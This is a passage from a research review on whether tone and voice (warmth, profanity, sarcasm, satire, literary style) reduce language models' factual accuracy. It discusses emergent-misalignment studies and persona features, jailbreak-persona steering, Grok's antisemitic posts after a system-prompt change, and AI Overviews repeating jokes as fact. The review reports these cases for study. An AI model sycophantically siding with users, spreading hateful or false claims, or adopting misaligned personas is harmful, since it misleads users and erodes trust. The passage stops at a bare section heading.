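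- **A control that differs in more than tone.** The unchanged replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, and the warm ones had been through a rewriting model. That model may have improved them in other ways. A fairer control would be a neutral paraphrase by the same model.

The newer study also provides little evidence about false beliefs, where Ibrahim and colleagues found larger effects. Its sycophancy test covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, and the original models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time, so warm training had little room to raise the rate.

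Shi and colleagues tested the effect of users' emotions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to factual questions. They compared two of the original models with their warm versions trained on the better-matched data. The added emotion hurt the warm models about as much as the originals on TriviaQA, and hardly affected either on TruthfulQA. On medical reasoning, the original Llama did much worse than its warm version, falling from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. The result shows that the earlier finding about sadness depends on how developers train for warmth, but doesn't refute it, because these models were only slightly warmer than the originals.

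The cold control is good evidence that tone affected Qwen2.5 32B, particularly when users were sad and mistaken. The neutral control is good evidence that fine-tuning alone can produce a loss as large as the 7.4-point average, so that average is not a reliable estimate of the loss warmth causes on plain questions. The true loss from warmth may be close to zero for some models. To settle this, a team would need to run the full four-model comparison with freely written answers, and ask each model to answer in both a warm and a plain voice. Neither team reported testing each model in both voices.

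Rewarding a model for empathy can also lower its scores on tests of knowledge and honesty. In a preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers, to make Qwen2.5 7B more empathetic. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about six points and its TruthfulQA score stayed the same. This was a single run with no neutral control.

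### Swearing and sarcasm

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, tested swearing, which is closer than warmth to the way people talk on a rough internet forum. The experimenter had Llama 3.1 8B describe topics from Wikipedia, and another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that added speculation, insulted the reader or changed more than the language. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained and trained a second copy on the polite originals as a control.

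The title refers to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. The experimenter asked both models open-ended questions from that research, such as what they would wish for. An automatic grader gave many of the profane model's answers very low marks. The experimenter read the 75 lowest and judged only 10 to be malicious and two selfish. Most of the rest were rude, opinionated or odd, like the answers of a person who swears a lot. The control produced no malicious answers.

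This fits the persona hypothesis. As far as the screening could ensure, the training answers changed only the language, yet the model also took on attitudes that often go with it. It told a bored user that the Svalbard Global Seed Vault holds basically every seed in existence, when the vault actually stores backup samples of crop seeds. Such exaggeration is normal in profane talk, and register contamination predicts this kind of loosened standard. But this is only one answer, and the experimenter didn't test factual accuracy, so we can't tell whether the profane model exaggerated more often than the control would have on the same subject.

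The low marks were partly due to the grader's bias against swearing. Some harmless answers still received poor marks after the experimenter changed graders and added an instruction to ignore profanity.

The effect may not depend on swearing. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that fine-tuning a GPT model on harmless answers about excrement also caused misalignment. Perhaps any training far enough from a polite assistant's usual manner weakens the habits that go with that manner. If so, training a model to write in a satirical voice might have similar effects even if satire's own standards of truth played no part.

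Developers can also give a model a consistent character through more elaborate methods than rewriting a few thousand answers. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to adopt 11 characters, including humorous and sarcastic ones. They used Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training, along with texts in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that this shaped character more effectively than system prompts or activation steering. They measured the change by the preferences a model reveals through its choices, which shows how thoroughly it has become sarcastic but not whether it has become less accurate. The sarcastic models would be good candidates for the four-model comparison, since sarcasm is much closer than warmth to the voice of a forum or a satirical paper.

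It is unclear how broadly such training changes a model's behaviour. If the changes are limited to narrow contexts, a developer could give a model a sarcastic voice without making its serious answers less reliable. But careful habits may also be limited to the contexts in which the model learned them. A model that learned in polite conversation to warn people about undercooked beans might not give the warning when it is being sarcastic.

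## Tone in the prompt and jokes in the sources

Most people who want a sarcastic chatbot ask for sarcasm in a system prompt or in the conversation rather than fine-tuning a model. Sources can also expose a model to a genre's voice, since a chatbot with search access may have to summarise a forum thread or a satirical article. As with the close-friend system prompt, neither route involves fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot explain any loss of accuracy.

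### An instruction to match the tone of a post

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok, which replies to posts on X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, a software update added some old instructions to the ones Grok was following. Grok went on to post antisemitic remarks, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI then apologised, removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

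xAI looked for the cause through ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to "reflect that in your response". The last asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, the line about tone led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

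On that account, an instruction about how to sound changed what Grok would assert, as register contamination predicts. But this is weak evidence about factual accuracy. The line covered a post's context as well as its tone, so Grok may have repeated claims already in a hateful thread. xAI had also changed instructions that concern claims directly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The harm was also mainly hateful content, and xAI's statement describes no test in which Grok answered the same factual questions with and without the line about tone.

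Grok had already produced Holocaust denial in the sober language of scholarly caution. In May 2025 it wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust "without primary evidence". Checking only Grok's rude replies for falsehoods would have missed this one.

Another episode Czopek describes shows how an edgy voice and false claims can end up together in training text. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. A model trained on unchecked replies like these could learn to associate the voice with falsehood.

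### Short answers and confident users

Giskard, the company that made *Phare*, tested how two more ordinary features of a prompt affect 17 models from 2024 and 2025. One was an instruction to be brief, such as "answer the question in a few words", which came with about half of the 876 test items Giskard built from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. The instruction made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false content, with drops of up to 20%.

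One of Giskard's examples, a request for the name of the first canine president of the United States, suggests why. The natural short answer is a name. A model can also reject the question in a few words ("there hasn't been one"), but it needs more words to explain that the premise is a joke.

Satirical headlines, memes and many forum replies are short. A prompt that asks for a headline therefore also asks for few words, and brevity alone may lower accuracy, whatever standards of truth the model associates with headlines. To measure the effect of the voice, a developer would need to compare the headline prompt with a neutral prompt that has the same word limit.

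Giskard also tested the effect of the user's confidence. It took 580 items based on conspiracy theories, urban legends and similar claims, and phrased them either doubtfully ("I heard somewhere that...") or confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models debunked confident claims significantly less often, by up to 15%. Some confident versions also cited a clever teacher or friends who were research scientists, so they offered apparent evidence as well as a confident tone.

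A model that resists one kind of wording may still fail with another. All three Claude models were sensitive to requests for brevity but not to the user's confidence, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed neither weakness. Giskard left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects they may fail differently.

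### Rude, polite and threatening questions

If the style of a message helps a model guess what kind of conversation it is in, then an insulting question might lead it to predict the kind of answers found on a rough forum. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) partly test this in *Mind Your Tone*. They took 10 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and added openings ranging from flattery ("you are never wrong") to threats ("I will destroy you"), with no opening in the neutral version. They ran every version ten times on each of four models. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

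| Tone of the question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 89.8 | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 90.0 | 72.6 | 80.3 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 81.1 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 90.0 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 90.7 | 64.2 | 71.2 |

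Tone did not affect the four models in a consistent direction. GPT-5-nano did worse as the questions became ruder, as the forum explanation would predict, but flattery hurt it about as much as strong rudeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better under threat than with a neutral question. Flattery was the most harmful tone for Flash Lite, which is hard to explain by a link between rough language and carelessness. GPT-4o hardly changed, except that it lost two points under threat.

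The small differences need particular caution. The gain of 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash is statistically significant across the ten runs, but it amounts to seven or eight questions out of 570, and repeating the same questions can't show that other questions would give the same result. Dobariya and Kumar had earlier found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones on a set of 50 questions, but the two scores are almost identical on the 570 MMLU questions.

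Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much some models reason before they answer. They found that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones, but they describe this explanation as speculative. If it is correct, the effect comes from how much the model reasons and does not involve its standards of truth.

The experiment also shares a limitation of multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they never responded to insults in an insulting tone.

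### Glue on pizza and rocks to eat

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results. Fortune (2024) quotes one that a reporter received: "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals". Another recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place.

In these errors, the model repeats a source's claim in a sober voice. The advice about rocks apparently came from The Onion's article, but the Overview kept none of the article's absurdity. It made the claim seem more plausible by limiting it to "the right rocks" and giving a nutritional reason.

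Google's *AI Overviews* explains that almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat and that there was hardly any serious writing on the question. ResFrac's copy of the Onion article was one of the few pages that addressed it. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. According to 9to5Google, a user had posted it on Reddit about a decade earlier. In both cases the search system selected a joke and the language model repeated it.

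Google responded by limiting satire and humour in AI Overviews, using fewer forum posts where they might mislead, and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. These measures target the sources and the questions, which is a sensible way to reduce claim uptake.

Removing the original joke may not be enough to stop the error. 9to5Google reports that AI Overviews later drew on news articles about the glue mistake and recommended glue again. A journalist who ridicules a claim usually has to repeat it, which puts the false sentence in a respectable publication. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Google was still not showing Overviews for the original glue and rocks searches, so the absence of the error on those searches doesn't prove that the model had learned to recognise the joke.

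AI Overviews have improved on ordinary questions. At the request of *The New York Times*, the startup Oumi checked 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The Miami Herald reports that 85% of the answers were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. However, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37%. Google told reporters that the study has "serious holes".

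A later analysis found a similar problem, with one in nine claims in AI Overviews unsupported by the sources they cited (Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). An unsupported claim may still be true, and neither analysis singles out jokes.

Fiction that is not a joke can still cause trouble, and a humour filter might miss it. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers convinced him for a time that he had missed something major in his reporting for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation.

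### Questions built from satire

AI Overviews search the web before answering, while Giskard's satirical items in *Phare* test whether models repeat jokes when they don't search. Giskard collected text from satirical sites, including The Onion, France's Le Gorafi and Spain's El Mundo Today, and from forums with ironic or misleading posts. It then turned the claims into questions and asked them as though they were serious. In one published example, Giskard asks a model which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins an election. The model names Italy, describes a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders and attributes the report to *Le Monde*, a serious newspaper.

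Three language models graded each answer by majority vote. If the question was absurd, the answer failed when it accepted the premise. If the question was reasonable and only the published answer was a joke, as with "what is the second most common cause of death?", the answer failed only when it repeated the joke as fact. Any other wrong answer passed, so the score measures resistance to satire and is a poor measure of general accuracy.

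A model can fail without having learned the joke in training. The question about French institutions already assumes that some country has such a plan, and a model that had never seen the article might accept that premise and invent the details. To separate the two explanations, Giskard would need questions with equally absurd premises that no satirist had published.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

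Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models given several kinds of text take account of each text's source. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan-fiction site and anonymous conspiratorial rants. Each document carried a matching web address. Because the subjects were invented, a model's training could not have supplied the answers.

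In the hardest task, a model received one fictional or anonymous document, some irrelevant web pages and a factual question. The prompt told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and decline to answer if it lacked reliable information. Every model gave the document's answer at least 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. In one fan-fiction document, a mother recalls that an institute for disabled people has a budget of $9.5 billion, and a model that gives this figure as the institute's budget is treating a character's memory as published fact.

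The models, especially the reasoning models, did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When asked, they could also correctly identify the better sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying the text they are given. If so, teaching a model to identify satire would solve only part of the problem, because the model must also refrain from using it.

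Style may have made the contradictions easier to resolve. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradictory detail into each pair. The models generally did worse, perhaps because both articles were in news prose. Satire may also be hard for models, because its language often imitates legitimate news, which *WISE* (2025) gives as a reason algorithms have trouble detecting it. A model that judges sources partly by style should dismiss a 4chan rant more readily than an Onion article. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

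### Sarcasm, hearsay and other ways of stating a claim

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by using single sentences instead of whole documents, which contain many clues at once. They took 3,462 facts, replaced the answer in each with a false one, and phrased each false claim in 19 ways that differed in grammatical form, evidence, certainty or tone. "The capital of France is London" might become a question, a report of a brother's belief, a formal statement or a sarcastic remark.

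After reading one of these sentences, a model had to say whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. Du and colleagues counted only facts that the model got right without the sentence. Among cases where the model clearly followed either the sentence or its own knowledge, they measured how often it followed the sentence. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and excluded two that knew too few of the facts.

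| More persuasive than average | Less persuasive than average |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany..." |
| Commands ("Remember that...") | "My brother believes..." |
| Formal language | "might be" |
| Citing an authority | Questions ("Isn't London...?") |
| "Suppose that..." | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Some of these results are sensible. A claim from a cited authority deserves more weight than one from somebody's brother, and a model that accepts a claim after "suppose that" may be treating it as a hypothetical. The effect of formal language fits the idea that models associate formality with reliable speakers, but the effect of baby talk does not.

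Sarcasm and the tone of social media are missing from both columns. The sarcastic sentences followed the pattern "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France." Someone who says this means that London is not the capital, so a model that understood the irony should follow the sentence less often than it follows a hesitant "might be". Sarcasm had no consistent effect across the 16 models. This is the study's closest result to satire, and it suggests that these models do not reliably treat irony as a reason for doubt. But the sarcasm came from short templates with no surrounding conversation, and averaging over many models may hide a few that understood it. The larger Llama and Gemma models followed false sentences less often than the smaller ones.

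Forum users often pass on things they have only heard. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much models discount such reports. Each item starts with a situation, such as wet ground and people holding umbrellas, and a conclusion, such as that it has rained. A new sentence, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then makes the conclusion more or less likely. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the probability that three of the models assigned to the conclusion.

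| Model | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, hearsay | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |

Hearsay had 2.0 to 8.9 points less influence than a learned fact in 13 of the 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested. For the three models in the table, it had about three quarters to nine tenths as much influence.

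The models discounted hearsay unevenly. Somebody who trusts hearsay less should give less weight to supporting and opposing reports alike, but OLMo discounted only the supporting ones and GPT-6.1 Sol mainly the opposing ones. Hearsay also led all three models to move in the wrong direction more often, with OLMo's share rising from 16% to 22%. Jhang's items have no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a discount was too small. But a phrase like "someone said" had a modest and somewhat erratic effect, which makes it a poor safeguard when a model reads a forum.

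### True stories that models call fake

A model can also be too suspicious of a genre. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge from the text alone whether news articles were real or fake. The main comparison used 1,421 entertainment gossip articles and 379 hard news articles on subjects such as politics and crime. All of them were real and came from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity stories.

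DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% of the true entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the true hard news stories. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the genres, so learning from text in which gossip is often false does not inevitably make a model distrust entertainment news.

Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true entertainment stories in the style of hard news while keeping their main claims. If style alone had caused the models to call true stories fake, they should have made fewer errors on the rewritten versions. DeepSeek called five stories fake before the rewriting and five afterwards, correcting three errors and making three new ones. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16, because it corrected two and made seven new ones. So few judgments changed that the rise could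 easily be due to chance, but neither model made fewer errors.

The reasons the models gave suggest that subject matter counted for more than tone. Lai examined 85 of the false alarms. In 35 of them, the model treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify, and in 27 it discounted entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of source (six cases showed both patterns). But models' explanations of their own judgments are not always accurate, and about a third of the cases fitted neither pattern. If the subject matter does cause the false alarms, changing a text's tone will not prevent them.

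A different instruction, to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, helped DeepSeek but did little for GPT-5.2. Lai excluded 94 of DeepSeek's 249 false alarms because the model had changed its verdict on them when given the original prompt again. Otherwise, the new instruction would have received credit for many of those changes. It corrected 77 of the remaining 155 false alarms, and DeepSeek was no worse at catching fake stories. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the instruction corrected three of 33 false alarms and led the model to call seven other true stories fake.

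## Where style and truth overlap inside the network

In experiments on training data and prompts, researchers judge a model by what it writes. They can also measure and change the numbers inside a model while it writes. If a model represents a voice and falsehood in partly the same way, pushing it towards the voice could lower its accuracy even without training on false sentences. OpenAI found signs of such an overlap for satire in GPT-4o, and a team at Renmin University of China reported one for literary styles and proposed a fix.

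### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, so a head processing "boils" might bring in information from "water". Each head produces a shorter list, often of 128 numbers. A list of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and changing the numbers moves the point in some direction.

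A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to pick up some information. Given a head's activations for formal and informal answers, for example, the probe would be the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. The weights define a direction that carries the information, but the model may not use it.

Activation steering tests whether the direction matters to the model. The simplest steering vector is the average activation for answers with a trait minus the average for answers without it. Researchers add it while the model is writing:

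new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

If steering the model along a direction makes its answers more formal, that direction affects formality. Steering too strongly makes the model write gibberish, so steering can itself cause general damage.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If a style direction and a truth direction have a cosine of −0.5, moving one unit along the style direction also means moving half a unit towards falsehood.

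To build a steering vector this way, researchers must choose the trait in advance, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without that choice. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the activations into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from that list. Each feature has its own direction, which can be used as a steering vector. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and then name it, so a name such as "satire" is their interpretation.

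### Satire features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 answers giving wrong advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Some of the advice was absurdly wrong and some was subtly wrong. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

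The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Steering the badly trained copies away from these features made them less misaligned.

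The strongest feature was a "toxic persona", which was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Six of the other nine features were at least loosely related to sarcasm.

| Feature | Text in which it is most active |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of what somebody said sarcastically |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
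| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
| Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |

The top three features in the table ranked just behind the toxic persona. In chats, they were most active when a user asked for a sarcastic assistant. One of the examples that most strongly activated the "sarcasm and satire" feature was a request for an article in the style of The Onion.

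The persona hypothesis offers an explanation. Cartoonishly bad advice is rare in earnest writing and common in satire, so a model could learn to predict it by acting more like a satirist. The differences between the copies fit this idea. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate "sarcasm and satire" and "sarcasm in fiction" and led to more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate "understatement".

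### From satire back to falsehood

In these experiments, training on false content activated features for a satirical voice. Register contamination is the reverse, where adopting a voice leads to false content, and these results don't imply it. For example, a training set might contain 20,000 sarcastic texts, 1,000 of which give absurd advice, and 100 sincere texts that also give absurd advice. About 91% of the texts with absurd advice would then be sarcastic, but only 5% of the sarcastic texts would contain such advice. A model could learn to treat absurd advice as a sign of sarcasm without learning to give it whenever it is sarcastic.

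Wang and colleagues briefly tested the reverse direction and found that steering GPT-4o with the "sarcasm and satire" feature can cause factual errors. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. The satire result is some of the most direct evidence that a satirical voice can make a model less accurate, because the researchers changed only the model's internal state and the users' questions did not ask for a joke.

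This evidence is still limited, because the team selected these ten features for causing misbehaviour. A sarcasm feature that left the model well behaved would have been excluded. They also steered with each feature about as strongly as the limit on incoherence allowed. To isolate the effect of satire, they would need to steer equally strongly towards a harmless style, such as formality, and count the errors again. The features may also combine voice and content. The "sarcastic advice" feature is most active on passages that are both sarcastic and bad advice, so adding it may supply the bad advice directly.

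*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, which removes the effects of subject matter. Training on harmful advice made sarcasm features more active in all four.

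They then steered well-behaved models with about 30 candidate features each. In the largest model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for sarcastic asides made 27 of 240 answers (11.25%) misaligned. Steering with a feature they called "informal expressive register" made 11.67% misaligned. Without steering, the model's well-behaved versions gave no misaligned answers. The informal feature is active on text that specifies a voice or persona, and it promotes words such as "sarcastic", "scathing", "emoji" and "tweets", so it is one of the features closest to a register in this sense.

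Steering alone doesn't explain these results. When Vetter and colleagues steered the three smaller models with randomly chosen features, the models gave coherent misaligned answers less than 1% of the time on average. But a feature for harmful "jailbreak" personas, which users invoke to get round a model's rules, produced such answers 62% of the time in Gemma 3, far more than either style feature. The test asked open-ended questions and scored how well the answers fitted human values, so it shows that an informal voice can bring harmful attitudes with it, but not that it brings factual errors.

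### Training on human writing

These effects came from training on answers written by language models. The results differ for human writing, which includes satirical articles, memes and most forum posts.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several collections of human-written text, including good and bad answers to math questions, general questions and answers, and secure and insecure code. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that exceeded their incoherence limits, misalignment was below 1% for every collection. Bad data gave only slightly worse results than good data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active.

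They also had GPT-4o minimally reword four collections. Many of the edits were hard to notice, yet training on the edited versions caused less incoherence and less misalignment. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training a model on wording unlike its own. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on raw satire might see a similar loss of coherence and mistake it for an effect of the genre.

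Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated three harmful features, one of them the jailbreak persona. They reformatted 1,000 of these pages as chatbot answers, keeping the tone and content, and fine-tuned models on them. The most misaligned of these models gave misaligned answers 4.58% of the time and was incoherent 32% of the time. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.42% of the time, with under 10% of its answers incoherent. Training on model-written answers based on random pages led to misaligned answers 3.96% of the time.

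This suggests that the training method matters a good deal for satire. Training a chatbot on a few hundred Onion articles might mostly make it less coherent, while training it on answers that another model wrote in The Onion's voice might change its character more. Neither team tried satire, and both measured misalignment rather than accuracy in these experiments.

### How StyliTruth tries to separate style from truth

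Developers can also use steering to give a chatbot a voice without retraining the model. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *StyliTruth* that existing steering methods make a model much less truthful when they give it a literary style. They attribute this to attention heads where the directions for style and truth overlap, and they designed their method to separate the two.

The method was tested mainly on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an older chat model from Alibaba. The styles were Shakespearean English and the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century novel.

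The method starts from pairs of answers. For style, it uses 3,998 questions, each with an ordinary and a Shakespearean answer, and 4,089 questions, each with an ordinary answer and one in the style of the novel. The two answers in each style pair are meant to say the same thing. For truth, it uses 2,312 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA.

The researchers next choose which heads to edit. They run each answer through the model and record every head's activation at the last token. For each head, they train one probe to tell stylised from ordinary answers and another to tell true from false ones. They train the probes on four fifths of the pairs and test them on the rest. The heads with the most accurate probes become the style heads and the truth heads, and some heads are in both groups.

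For each style head, the researchers subtract the activation for the ordinary answer from the activation for the stylised one. With N pairs of answers and d numbers per head, this gives an N × d matrix of differences, ΔA_s. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences each accounts for. The top K directions make up the style subspace. The same procedure on the true and false answers gives a matrix ΔA_t and a truth subspace.

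In heads that belong to both groups, the method removes the style directions from the truth differences:

P = I − V_s V_sᵀ

ΔA_t′ = ΔA_t P

Here the columns of V_s are the K style directions, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P removes the part of each truth difference that lies within the style subspace. A second decomposition of what is left gives new truth directions perpendicular to all K style directions.

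While the model writes, StyliTruth adds both kinds of direction to the activation a of a shared head:

a′ = a + Σ λ_s,i v_s,i + Σ λ_t,i v_t,i

In the other heads it adds only style or only truth. It recalculates the strength of each push, λ, for every token:

λ_i = (σ_i / d) × ((ā⁺ − a) · v_i) × γ

The singular value σ_i is larger for directions that account for more of the differences. The middle term measures how far the current activation falls short of ā⁺, the average for stylised answers (or for true answers, in the case of a truth direction). If a token's activation is already close to the Shakespearean average along some direction, the push there is close to zero. The developer sets the overall strengths, γ, separately for style and truth.

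### What the edited models got right

Shen and colleagues compared StyliTruth with five other steering methods on TruthfulQA questions, translated into Chinese for the novel's style. A classifier judged whether each answer was in the right style. GPT-4o, told to ignore style, judged whether it was correct and whether it was helpful. The table gives percentages, and "true" means both correct and helpful.

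| Method | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: true | *Red Chamber*: in style | *Red Chamber*: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 39 | 23.6 | 8 | 59.7 |
| Vector prompt | 99 | 8.3 | 99 | 22.2 |
| CAA | 81 | 13.9 | 96 | 29.2 |
| ITI | 99 | 19.4 | 98 | 9.7 |
| DRESS | 98 | 33.3 | 99 | 30.6 |
| StyliTruth | 98 | 38.9 | 91 | 50.0 |

LM Steer did best on truth when the target was the novel's style, but only because it rarely produced that style. Among the methods that did produce it, StyliTruth was the most truthful in both languages.

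The table has no row for the unedited model, so it can't show how much any method reduced truthfulness. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) made that comparison in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They steered seven models towards honesty and found an improvement over no steering in six of them.

An addition to the 2026 version of StyliTruth partly fills the gap. It varies K, the number of directions in each subspace, for the *Red Chamber* style. With K set to 0, the model is in effect unedited, and 68.1% of its answers were true. StyliTruth therefore lowered that share by 18 percentage points, while the rival methods that achieved the style lowered it by 38 to 58. StyliTruth's loss is much smaller, but still too large for truthfulness to be called "intact", as it is in the abstract. There is no K = 0 figure for the Shakespeare style.

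The test was also small. All the truth scores in the table are multiples of 1/72, which implies 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth answered 28 questions correctly in Shakespearean English and DRESS answered 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the novel's style, StyliTruth answered 36 correctly and DRESS answered 22, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The 2026 version adds results for three more models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. StyliTruth again gave more true answers than every rival that put at least half of its answers into the style, though its lead ranged from one question to about ten. One of the new rows matches a row for the original model in all eight figures, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, but the direction of the result is consistent across models.

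### Damaged answers

Many of the published answers suggest general damage rather than standard shift, because steering seems to have harmed the model's ability to write.

Shen and colleagues introduce the problem with a DRESS answer on whether any birds can add as well as humans. It begins "N neth erst been documented that fowls of the feathered sort can add". They present this as a false claim that birds can. But the opening looks like a garbled "it has never been documented", and the full answer in their appendix ends by denying that birds can match human precision, so the answer seems to be right but badly worded.

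The Chinese examples are stranger. The model steered with ITI told the user to take off a shirt when asked what would happen if you walked into a wardrobe. It answered a question about whether Apple computers can get viruses with a phrase meaning roughly "why bother about that?" The second reply would count as true under TruthfulQA's original rules, but GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct, so replies like these could lower the truth score without containing a false claim.

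Fluent answers could also be wrong. StyliTruth's answer about the Middle Ages repeats the popular misconception that scholars generally believed the Earth was flat. The example does not show whether the Shakespearean voice caused this error, because it does not include the unedited model's answer.

Truth, style and the combined score all tended to fall as the researchers edited more heads, which also points towards damage. They suggest that editing unrelated heads harms the model's basic ability to write. If so, some of the loss at lower settings may have the same cause.

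Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction would help separate the two explanations. If that lowered accuracy as much as the Shakespearean push did, the style would not be the cause. The researchers could also ask the model for Shakespearean English in an ordinary prompt, without editing its activations. Accurate answers would show that this model can use the voice and still get the facts right, and that the steering caused the errors.

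### How much truth the projection removes

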